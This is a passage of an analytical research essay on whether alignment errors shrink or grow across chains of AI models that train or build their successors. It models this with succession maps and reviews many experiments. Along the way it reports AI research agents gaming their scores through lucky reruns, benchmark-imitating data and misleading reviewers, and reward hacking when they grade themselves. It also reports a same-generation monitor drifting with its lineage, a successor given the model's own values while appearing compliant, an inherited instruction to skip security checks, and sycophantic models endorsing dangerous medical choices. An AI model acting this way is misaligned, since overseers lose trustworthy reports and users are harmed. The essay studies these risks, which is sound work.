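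Continuing from the parent's weights is not enough to cause growth. Continued document training produced no clear amplification, and in chat training, continued chains behaved much like restarted ones. The team also saw growth when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model, even though the scores of neighbouring generations barely differed early in the chain.

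Amplified models often stopped making sense. After chat training, a superstitiously optimistic model reached nearly the maximum trait score with answers that were mostly lucky emojis. Hopeless Llama models repeated apologies in a loop, and misaligned models from document training wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural protection against runaway traits, but the protection is incomplete. Preference-trained models kept fairly high coherence scores, although their sentences became very short. Amplified sycophantic models also stayed fluent while praising users who planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils.

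### Repeating the runs that grew

The team then repeated some of the amplified chat-training runs. They kept the seed model and changed only the random seeds for the later generations. In the two cases they highlight, superstitious optimism grew again in 0 of 10 repeats and sycophancy in 5 of 10. When they also retrained the seed model, none of these repeats grew. The full set of repeats is larger:

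| Trait | Grew again, same seed model | Grew again, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted chain | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chain | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The results for retrained seed models are weaker evidence than they look, because many of those models never acquired the trait. Scores rose very steeply with the number of seeding examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples took the seed model from the 5-point threshold to the 40-point one, and two more examples took it past 80. The team used the same number of examples when retraining, but the starting scores changed. To test whether growth depends on one particular seed model, they would need retrained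 seed models with the same score as the original.

### The runs as a succession map

Reading Roe and colleagues' results as a succession map is an interpretation, because they did not fit one. Their paper is titled *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which for a map means f(f(x)) = f(x). Two very different maps satisfy this. If f(x) = x, every child copies its parent and a planted fault lasts forever. If f(x) = 0, the first child loses the fault and none of its descendants has it.

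In chains where a trait held steady, the curve is close to f(x) = x, with a slope near 1 and almost no restoring force. Long chains make it possible to measure such a slope precisely. If a trait keeps at least 90% of its strength for 20 generations, the average slope is at least 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.995.

A slope near 1 also lets random changes accumulate, because later generations do not correct them. At a slope of 1, the standard deviation of these changes after k generations is √k times that of one generation. If each generation adds noise of 5 points, such a chain has about an 11% chance of being at least 15 points above its start in the sixth generation. For a chain that starts at its fixed point and has a slope of 0.6, the chance is below 1%. Some of the amplified runs may therefore be random drift. This would fit the fact that they appeared in small datasets, where chance matters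 most, and that superstitious optimism did not grow again. Drift is a poor explanation for hopelessness, which grew again in two-thirds of the chains restarted from the same seed models. That could happen if the seed models were slightly above a basin edge, because most of their chains would climb while noise would carry the others back down.

Restarting from the original model supplies a restoring force of its own. Suppose the original model has error x₀, and training moves each fresh copy a fraction w of the way towards its parent's behaviour. Then

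f(x) = x₀ + w(x − x₀).

The fixed point is the original model's error and the slope is w. If w is 0.9 and the parent's error is 50 points above the original model's, the gap shrinks to about 17 points after ten generations. This happens whatever the parent's values are, because the correction comes from the original model and from imperfect copying. Decay in a restarted chain is therefore not evidence for the basin hypothesis. The correction also leaves the original model's own errors in place.

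In continued preference training, each round pushes the child further from the original model than its parent was. A simple version is

f(x) = x₀ + (1 + g)(x − x₀),

with g above zero. If g is 0.5, an excess of 5 points becomes 7.5, 11, 17, 25 and then 38. The original model is now at an unstable fixed point, and the trait grows until something else stops it. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of preference rounds that build on one another. This has a cost, because a developer who returns to the original model also gives up the improvements those rounds made.

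### A trait that fades more and more slowly

The first generation of a chain can be a poor guide to later ones. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to pass a preference for owls down chains of models. They first trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. Each copy then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, a filter removed any that contained words, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. They repeated this step ten times and asked every model for 60 answers to questions about choosing an animal.

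The seeded models mentioned owls in every answer. Their children did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model did so in none of 300. The nine steps after the first each kept about 90% of the parent's rate on average. If every step had kept only 55.6%, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in 0.3% of answers. The first step differs from the others because the seeded parent learned from text about owls, whereas every later parent learned from numbers. A succession map for this procedure should leave the first step out, or at least treat it separately.

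Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the original model's, in the direction that the seeded models of the other two lineages had moved. The tenth generation still had about 58% of the seeded model's shift. On average, models kept 95.5% of their parent's shift up to the fifth generation and 98.5% after that. Under a straight map with its fixed point at zero, they would keep the same share in every generation.

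The shift closely follows a power law. In generation k it is proportional to k^(−0.11), and a curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three to within 0.002. If this continues, doubling the length of the chain reduces the shift by only about 7%, and 45% of the seeded model's shift will remain after a hundred generations. As a map from one generation's shift to the next, the power law implies a restoring force that almost vanishes as the shift gets smaller. One generation lowers a shift x by about 0.11x/k. Since k is proportional to x^(−1/0.11), the restoring force is proportional to x^(1 + 1/0.11), or roughly x¹⁰, so halving the shift would weaken the force about a thousandfold.

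The trait could also be approaching a floor, meaning a stable fixed point above zero. Vo and colleagues say that ten generations are too few to distinguish a floor from slow decay to zero. Extending the same chains would help only gradually, but researchers could start a new chain below the suspected floor. The trait should grow in that chain if the floor is real, and stay the same or shrink if the trait is just decaying slowly.

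These figures describe three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three seeded models because a large share of their output passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight seeded models, although all eight mentioned owls in every answer. The owl rate can also reach zero while the trait remains. Without the default instruction used in their training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still present.

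### One straight line for a hundred chains

Chains from many starting points produce many curves, and researchers need a way to summarise them. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, introduced a method for summarising chains of text. One instance of a language model rewrote a text, another instance rewrote the result, and so on for 50 steps, with no retraining. The three tasks were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each combination of task and model, with six models in all, had 100 chains, from 20 human-written texts and five random seeds.

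The texts could change completely. One chain began with an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had mocked his combat record. After GPT-3.5 had continued it 50 times, the text had become a tribute to a dead friend. The rephrasing chain preserved much more of the original and ended with a politer message breaking off the friendship.

Perez and colleagues scored the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of each text. For each property, they fitted a straight line to the final scores against the initial ones:

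final score = I + s × initial score.

They then treated all 50 steps as one long step and asked where repeating it would lead. The score that the line returns unchanged is

l = I/(1 − s).

Each long step multiplies the score's distance from l by s, so the score converges on l if s is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call l the position of an *attractor* and 1 − s its strength. If the line is flat, all chains end at about the same score wherever they start, while a slope near 1 means chains largely keep their starting scores.

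By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attractors were strongest for toxicity, and looser tasks produced stronger attractors than rephrasing did. Strength depends on chain length, so a strength measured over 50 steps isn't comparable with a one-generation slope. On a linear map, a slope of 0.5 over 50 steps is a slope of 0.986 per step.

The same method would work for chains of models, with the seeded parent's alignment error as the initial score. But a straight line can be seriously misleading if the chains have more than one place to end. Suppose researchers spread their starting scores evenly between 0 and 1. Chains that start below 0.5 end at 0.2, and chains that start above it end at 0.8. The covariance between initial and final scores is the gap between the two endings, 0.6, multiplied by the integral of (x − 0.5) from 0.5 to 1, which is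 0.125. This gives 0.075. The variance of the starting scores is 1/12, so

s = 0.075/(1/12) = 0.9

I = 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05

l = 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

The basin edge is at 0.5. Chains on both sides move away from it and none end there, but the method wrongly places a weak attractor at that score. A chain that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.8, while the line predicts a final score of 0.59.

Small changes to the example produce other errors:

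| Basin edge | Where chains end | Fitted slope | Reported attractor | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.20 | none | none |
| 0.7 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

If the score is alignment error, the example with the edge at 0.7 is the most dangerous, because the line predicts that the chains will approach zero error, when 30% of them end at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2.

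Something like this may have happened in the telephone experiments. For two of the six models, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, the positivity scores formed two clusters, but the method still gave a single attractor. Two clusters do not prove that there are two basins, because individual chains might move from one cluster to the other. Researchers could test this by following individual chains and checking whether the starting score predicts the final cluster. If there are two basins, a plot of final against initial scores will show two flat bands with a step between them, which is easy to see without fitting a line.

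### Starting people and models in different places

The idea of starting chains from different places is older than language models. Researchers who study how languages and customs change use the term *iterated learning* for a process in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. One theorem in this field describes where such chains end up. Suppose all learners begin with the same beliefs p(h) about which rule h is likely. Each sees some data d, picks a rule from its updated beliefs p(h|d), and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If one learner's rule follows the distribution p(h), its data follow the corresponding distribution p(d), and the next learner picks rule h′ with probability

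Σ p(h′|d)p(d) = p(h′),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The learners' initial beliefs therefore reproduce themselves, and under fairly general conditions chains from any start settle into that distribution. In a restarted chain of AI models, the original model's tendencies play the part of the initial beliefs.

A chain that settles into a distribution can still move within it. If the learners' beliefs favour two rules, a chain may spend many generations at one before switching to the other by chance. In a short experiment, either rule would look permanent.

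Psychologists tested the theory on 288 students in 2007, in 32 chains of nine. Each student learned to predict the length of one bar from the length of another, using 50 examples, and the student's answers in a later test became the next student's examples. Eight chains each began with a rising straight line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs.

Twenty-eight chains settled on the rising line, most within a few generations. Three settled on the falling line, two of which had started there and one from random pairs. The remaining chain never settled. In the eight chains that started with the rising line, the students kept reproducing it, and their answers contained no sign that another line could also persist. The experimenters found that the falling line could persist because they had also started chains from other starting points.

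Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) write in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* that the human chains converged regardless of their start, overlooking those that settled on the falling line. They looked for the same convergence in language models. Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when models train on their own output. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages and a fresh copy of the original LLaMA-2-7B or Mistral-7B trained on them. Some chains started from ordinary text and others from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar.

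One of their scores measures how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Over ten generations of the LLaMA-2 chains, it fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 for regular text, so the gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. Fitting the telephone-game line to these two pairs gives a slope of 0.18 and an attractor at 0.29. But a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so a second basin could not have been detected from these starts. Both starting scores were also above the apparent attractor, and nobody knows whether a chain that started below it would rise.

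In the chains that started from ordinary text, the average score rose from 0.43 in the first generation to 0.47 in the third, then fell to 0.44 in the fifth and fell again after that. The score therefore rose after 0.43 but fell after 0.44. A smooth, gently changing curve f(x) that predicts each generation's score from the previous one could not produce opposite changes from such similar scores, so something else about the models must have changed in between. An experiment that stopped after three generations would have suggested that the score was growing.

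Guo and colleagues also added a filter. A larger model judged whether each passage was useful for answering questions, internally consistent and easy to summarise faithfully, and they trained on only the best 70%. With this filter, the score was 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. A judge from a different model family gave almost the same result, 0.47. The filter may have changed the score at which the chain settles, or it may only have slowed the decline. Guo and colleagues estimate that filtered chains converge about half as fast as unfiltered ones. At that rate, filtered chains would have moved only about 60% of the way to their settling score by the tenth generation.

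## Chains in which the parent model builds its successor

In the chains described so far, researchers made nearly all the decisions, including the prompts, the filter, the training method and the amount of data. The parent model only supplied text or ratings. The basin hypothesis is about a parent that makes such decisions itself. If a successor started to flatter its users during training, a parent working as a researcher could notice this and add training data to counter it. It could also ignore the flattery because nobody is scoring it, or report a fix that doesn't work. A parent that only writes number sequences never faces this choice, so its chain can show how faults pass through data but not whether aligned models correct their successors.

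### Three sources of restoring force

Even when the parent runs the research, its successor may be better aligned for reasons unrelated to the parent's values. The training procedure can correct misalignment, as it does when every generation restarts from the same well-behaved original model. Outside checks can correct it too, because bad work fails human review and benchmarks whatever the motives behind it. The remaining source of correction is the parent's own intent, which Christiano's argument relies on. An aligned parent would look for faults that nobody had asked it to find.

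Developers need to know how much each source contributes because the three fail in different circumstances. A new training method can immediately remove the procedure's contribution. Outside checks weaken when models produce work that people can't judge. The parent's intent weakens as its error grows, so it is least reliable in the lineages that most need correcting.

It helps to separate two roles that a parent can play. Let b be the error of the model that does the research (the *builder*), and let t be the error, before training, of the model it works on (the *target*). If the effects are linear, then

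child's error = αb + βt.

Here β is the share of the target's error that remains after a builder with no error has trained it, and α is how much each unit of the builder's error adds. In a continued chain, the parent trains a copy of itself, so the builder's error b and the target's error t both equal the parent's error x, and the succession map is f(x) = (α + β)x. If β is 0.35, a perfectly aligned builder removes 65% of any target's error, but the lineage returns to its fixed point only if α is below 0.65. If α is 0.8, the slope is 1.15 and errors grow, even though every experiment with an aligned builder would show a large correction. In a restarted chain, the target is the same each time, so the slope is α alone.

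### Claude as an alignment researcher

In August 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model, and the agent used the result to plan its next attempt.

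Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator computed

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and it combined the shares by taking their geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would get 60%, and a method that closed 90% on one and nothing on the other would get zero. The agents therefore had to improve every benchmark at once. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

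| Failure | Target model | Share of gap closed | Size of larger test model, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
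| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

These results come from the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, so luck inflates them somewhat. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. But the winning methods also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they still worked on the larger models. They reduced the failures in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The side effects are less certain. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026),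 changes "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it.

Chen and colleagues banned training on the output of Claude or any other frontier model, so the agents could not have succeeded by passing on Claude's habits through data. About three-quarters of the methods used answers that the target had written. The gains came from decisions about how to select those answers and train on them, the kind of influence that the earlier chains left out.

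Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes one of its experiments as a first test of whether Claude might one day align its stronger successors directly. In this experiment, the part of the study most like real succession, the weaker model worked on the stronger one, reversing the usual order. Claude Sonnet 5 was given an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten alignment failures together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full process. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement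 learning on other tasks, which a real successor would also undergo.

### Would a misaligned builder have done as well?

The study varied the target but not the builder's alignment, so it provides evidence about β but not α. It also used strong outside scoring throughout. A builder that cared only about its score would have had good reason to do the same work, because it could raise the score only by improving several benchmarks together under rules that a monitor enforced. Hacker Opus, the reward-seeking model described earlier, might have done well at this task.

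The work also did not require much moral insight. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published technique. In a single comparison, removing the literature survey reduced how much of the sycophancy gap was closed, from 29.4% to 20.7%. Any capable model that can read the literature could have found these methods. People had already decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them, and those are the decisions that depend most on values.

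Opus 4.8 is presumably well aligned, but it sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 research attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it made training data that imitated the benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what a method did. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure.

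Cheating is far more common when agents grade themselves. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models cheated unprompted in 30.5% of attempts at research-pipeline tasks, compared with 2.9% for narrower, task-specific ones. One of the research tasks was to certify a model, and every model that attempted it graded its own work with an evaluation it had written. The models and tasks differ from those in Anthropic's study, so comparing 2.4% with 30.5% is only suggestive, but the difference fits the view that outside scoring explains much of the good conduct.

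The monitor in Anthropic's study was itself Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning. But in a lineage that has drifted, a monitor from the same generation would have drifted too, so it would no longer be an outside check and its errors would add to α.

There is little direct evidence about what parent models intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. That is reassuring about deliberate harm, but an assistant that never sabotages research may still make no effort to find its successor's faults. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question in which the misaligned option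 is to give a successor the model's own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification. A model's answer to such a question may not match what it would do over weeks of research.

A parent model with good intentions may still build a misaligned successor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets sabotage aside and argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. An honest parent and its human reviewers could therefore miss the same systematic error and become confident in a misaligned successor. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid tasks that are hard to supervise, so their results don't show how well automated researchers would handle them.

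### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes 54 runs with no outside scoring. Six models were given tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations it designed, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was worthwhile. The model had no assigned goal in a third of the runs, was asked to make itself happier in another third, and was asked to make itself better in the rest.

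Models declared themselves finished in 31 runs. The two Claude models did so in all 18 of their runs, usually within three versions, whereas GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its own drafts, and GPT-4o rejected only 3.6%. A builder's account of its own improvements can be nearly useless. When GPT-4o adopted its fiftieth version, it announced major advances in empathy and ethics, but it had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives and headings.

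All six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even after a hundred rewrites. A stable fixed point is only one possible explanation. The weights never changed, so the same trained model wrote every version and could have kept pulling the text back to these values, as in a restarted chain. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved under them. Every run started from an empty prompt, so the results don't show what a model would do with a bad one. Researchers could test this by running the same loop from a prompt that tells the model to flatter users, and counting how often the model deletes the instruction.

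In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) started their agents from different values. Agents running Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. A short statement in the agent's instructions favoured one of four kinds of value from a psychological theory: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement or self-transcendence. Control agents received either no values statement or a passage of irrelevant text. The study ran each statement ten times on each of six coding tasks.

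In the main experiments, the software restored the original statement before every session. The programs written under different values started out similar but diverged over the sessions. On one programming contest problem, all ten openness runs outscored all ten conservation runs.

Liang and colleagues then let agents on that task revise their own values in each session, and the spread of scores shrank roughly threefold. The openness runs got worse and the conservation runs got better, as one would expect if something were pulling both towards a common middle.

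Several things weaken the comparison with a succession map. The scores measure how good the programs were, so they don't directly measure alignment or even whether the values converged. Most of the revised statements became specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length, so the original values may have got lost among technical notes. Even if the values did converge, they did not reach a particularly good point, since the openness agents lost performance by moving towards it. A restoring force of this kind would pull a well-aligned parent's descendants away from good values as readily as it pulled others away from bad ones.

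### A straight line for drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, offer a formula for how far a self-improving system will drift. If Δ is the drift after cycle c, and quality rises by μ per cycle on average, they approximate the expected drift by

E[Δ at cycle c + 1] ≈ L × E[Δ at cycle c] + Lμ.

This is a straight succession map with slope L. Its fixed point is

D = Lμ/(1 − L).

With L = 0.8 and μ = 0.05, drift settles at 0.2. If L is 1 or more and quality keeps rising, drift grows without limit.

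The formula assumes that L is the same at every level of drift, which rules out a basin edge. Sahoo and colleagues also assume the stable case. They define a "contractive regime" as one in which L is below 1 and show what follows, but they never estimate L.

Their own experiments suggest the formula fits poorly. Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual problems, using feedback in its prompts. Quality rose by 0.088 on average over about nine cycles, or roughly 0.01 per cycle, and drift levelled off near 0.35. Putting these numbers into the formula for D gives an L of about 0.97. At that value, drift starting from zero would cover less than 15% of the distance to its final level in five cycles, but in the experiments it levelled off within three to five cycles.

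The drift index measures how much a model's answers have changed from the starting model's, rather than alignment error. It combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model is misaligned, the index measures departure from misalignment. It would then give a good score to a lineage that stayed misaligned and flag one that became aligned.

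### The missing experiment

To find out how much the parent's intent contributes, researchers would have to vary the builder and the target separately. They would pair aligned and misaligned builders with aligned and misaligned targets, and run every pair with and without outside checks. The invented results below use an error of 0 for aligned models and 0.8 for misaligned ones. In these results, α is 0.05 and β is 0.3 with checks, while α is 0.6 and β is 0.55 without them.

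| Builder | Target | Child's error with checks | Child's error without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned | Misaligned | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Misaligned | Aligned | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | 0.28 | 0.92 |

Anthropic's study corresponds to one cell in this table, with an error of 0.24. That cell alone does not show that the same lineage could get worse once people stopped checking.

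To isolate the effect of the training procedure, researchers would add a comparison in which a fixed recipe, chosen in advance, replaces the builder's decisions. In runs without checks, the builder would see no scores and nobody would reject its work, but the researchers would still test each child afterwards on questions the builder knew nothing about. Suppose the recipe takes a misaligned target from 0.80 to 0.60 without checks. The procedure then removes 0.20, an aligned builder's decisions remove another 0.16, and the checks remove another 0.20. A misaligned builder's decisions instead add 0.32 to the recipe's 0.60.

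Testing only one generation would not be enough to tell whether the child can continue the correction. When the aligned builder works without checks on a misaligned target, it produces a child with an error of 0.44, which looks like a successful correction. If the same builder goes on to train that child and its descendants, the error falls to 0.24, 0.13 and 0.07 over the next three generations. If each child instead builds the next model, the error rises to 0.51, 0.58 and 0.67, because the first child was not aligned enough to continue the work.

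The builders would also have to be equally good at research. The contest results of Liang and colleagues show that a few lines about values can change how well an agent performs, so a misaligned builder might produce worse successors only because it is less competent. Researchers could compare the builders on research tasks unrelated to alignment, or check whether a misaligned builder's successors are also less capable in general.

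Hacker Opus would be an obvious candidate for the misaligned builder, but it might reverse the pattern in the table. The misbehaviour that Qi and colleagues saw depended on a grader, so outside checks might provoke its misconduct as well as catch it. A builder with a lasting aim of its own would be a different test, and results from one builder could not replace results from the other.

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no trial of this crossed design. The nearest equivalent is Askin and colleagues' comparison of aligned and misaligned teachers, but those teachers made no research decisions. The researchers also filtered only the misaligned teachers' answers, so the two arms differed in their checks as well as their teachers. Agents in *RSI Control* (2026) tried to give a successor harmless properties that were not in its specification, but only because the researchers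 had told them to.

The most worrying result comes from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites a second, task-solving agent and also its own method of making improvements. Tasks in a contaminated benchmark led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. If the clean benchmark did not penalise insecure code, outside checks put no pressure on the system to correct this fault. The first agent did not correct it unprompted either, although nobody had made that agent misaligned.

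Pu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that found little evidence of repair across successor systems. They recommend *paired continuations*, in which researchers copy a system, change the improvement method in one copy, and let both continue with equal budgets. The crossed design could similarly give identical copies of a target to different builders. *Third Eye* (2026) has already followed related models to study capability. It made three versions of each parent on equal training budgets and took each version through three more rounds of self-training, giving 576 continuations in total. The results depended on how many rounds had passed and varied substantially between models. If the same is true of alignment, a crossed experiment on one model would not settle the question for others.

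## Finding the edge of a basin

The simplest way to learn how to search for a basin edge is to start with a training loop whose edge we can calculate. Suppose a parent model answers thousands of similar yes-or-no questions three times each, and each answer is right with probability p. Its child trains on the majority answers and becomes exactly as accurate on new questions as those answers were. A majority is right if all three answers are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The succession map is therefore

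f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A parent with an accuracy of 0.9 has a child at 0.972 and a grandchild at 0.998. A parent at 0.45 has descendants at 0.425, 0.389 and 0.336, and its later descendants end up always wrong. At 0.5 each child matches its parent, so 0.5 is the edge of the basin.

The physicist Serge Galam used the same map to model how opinions spread when people meet in threes and adopt the majority view. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of this work, lists the stable fixed points at 0 and 1 and the unstable one at 0.5. Bigger groups don't move the edge, but they make chains move away from it faster. The map's slope at 0.5 is 1.5 for groups of three and about 2.5 for groups of nine. *Deviations from the Majority* (2021) reports that with groups of nine, a start at 0.48 falls to 0.45, then 0.38, 0.23 and 0.03.

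At p = 1 the slope, 6p(1 − p), is zero, so small error rates shrink quickly. An error rate of 2% falls to about 0.1% in one generation. But the slope at p = 1 doesn't determine where the edge is. Suppose a stricter procedure trains the child on the wrong answer unless at least four of five samples are right. Its map, 5p⁴ − 4p⁵, also has a slope of zero at p = 1, but its edge is at about 0.87. A parent at 0.8 would have a child at 0.90 under the first procedure and at 0.74 under the second.

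### Training on a model's own votes

Developers already use a gentler version of this loop. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. Each step moves the model only slightly towards its majority answer. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, proved that the edge is still at 0.5. If C of K sampled answers are right, where K is odd, the average change in p is

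dp/dt = ηp(1 − p) × E[sign(C − K/2) × √(C(K − C))/K],

where η is the learning rate and E denotes an average over possible samples. The sign is positive when the majority is right. The square root is zero when all the answers agree, because the training method learns only from differences between them.

With three samples, the formula needs only two cases. Two right answers have probability 3p²(1 − p) and push p up, while one right answer has probability 3p(1 − p)² and pushes p down equally hard. The result is

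dp/dt = √2 × ηp²(1 − p)²(2p − 1).

Only the last factor can change sign, and it does so at 0.5, which is also the edge when the model copies the majority outright. Near p = 1 the movement is proportional to the square of the remaining error, so one small training step has a slope of 1 there, while copying the majority has a slope of 0.

This proof covers the average update but not the randomness of sampling. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how that randomness affects which answer wins when two start almost level. Let g be the initial gap between the two answers' scores inside the model, and let S be the standard deviation of the noise that voting adds to the gap. The runner-up wins with probability Φ(−g/S), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Noise from early votes contributes most to S, because a gap that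 opens early has longer to grow.

The edge also need not be where the two leading answers are tied. A network's answers share parameters, so training that suppresses unpopular answers also shifts the two leaders, and an answer that starts slightly ahead may still lose. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling in three models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, and predicted the winners before any training. They scored the predictions by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome; a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Their error was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. When they trained on up to 64 questions together and continued for 300 steps, no answer that had reached a probability of 95% later lost its lead. These results cover only single-letter answers.

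### How wrong votes can still help

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual maths problems through majority-vote training. Across three models, performance got worse on 21.6% of the problems, while the models newly learned only 0.7%. Once a wrong answer had won the vote, the right one rarely came back. Average accuracy hid these losses. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems in one benchmark and newly learned 0.2%, but its average accuracy there rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on problems it could already solve.

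Other experiments seem to contradict the idea of an edge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model's scores on two competition benchmarks had improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examined 66 hard problems that were not in the training data and that its model's majority answer got wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

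These findings are compatible because the edge at 0.5 applies to one question trained on its own votes, and the improvements were on other questions. One explanation is that training teaches a model to give its most common answer more often, including on questions it wasn't trained on. If the model gets an unseen question right 60% of the time, this raises its accuracy, even if training reinforced wrong answers to other questions. This is roughly how He and colleagues explain their result.

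According to Wilson and colleagues, wrong majorities became right because of the way training combines many questions. A habit of committing to favourites cannot explain this change. In a typical batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question itself. The right votes push the model in a common direction, while the wrong ones push in unrelated directions and partly cancel. In an invented example, suppose each right vote adds 1 unit in the common direction and each wrong vote adds 3 units in a random one. If 60% of the votes in a batch of 256 are wrong, the right votes add up to 102 units and the wrong ones to only about 3 × √154 ≈ 37. In a batch of 10, the totals are 4 and about 7, so the wrong votes outweigh the right ones.

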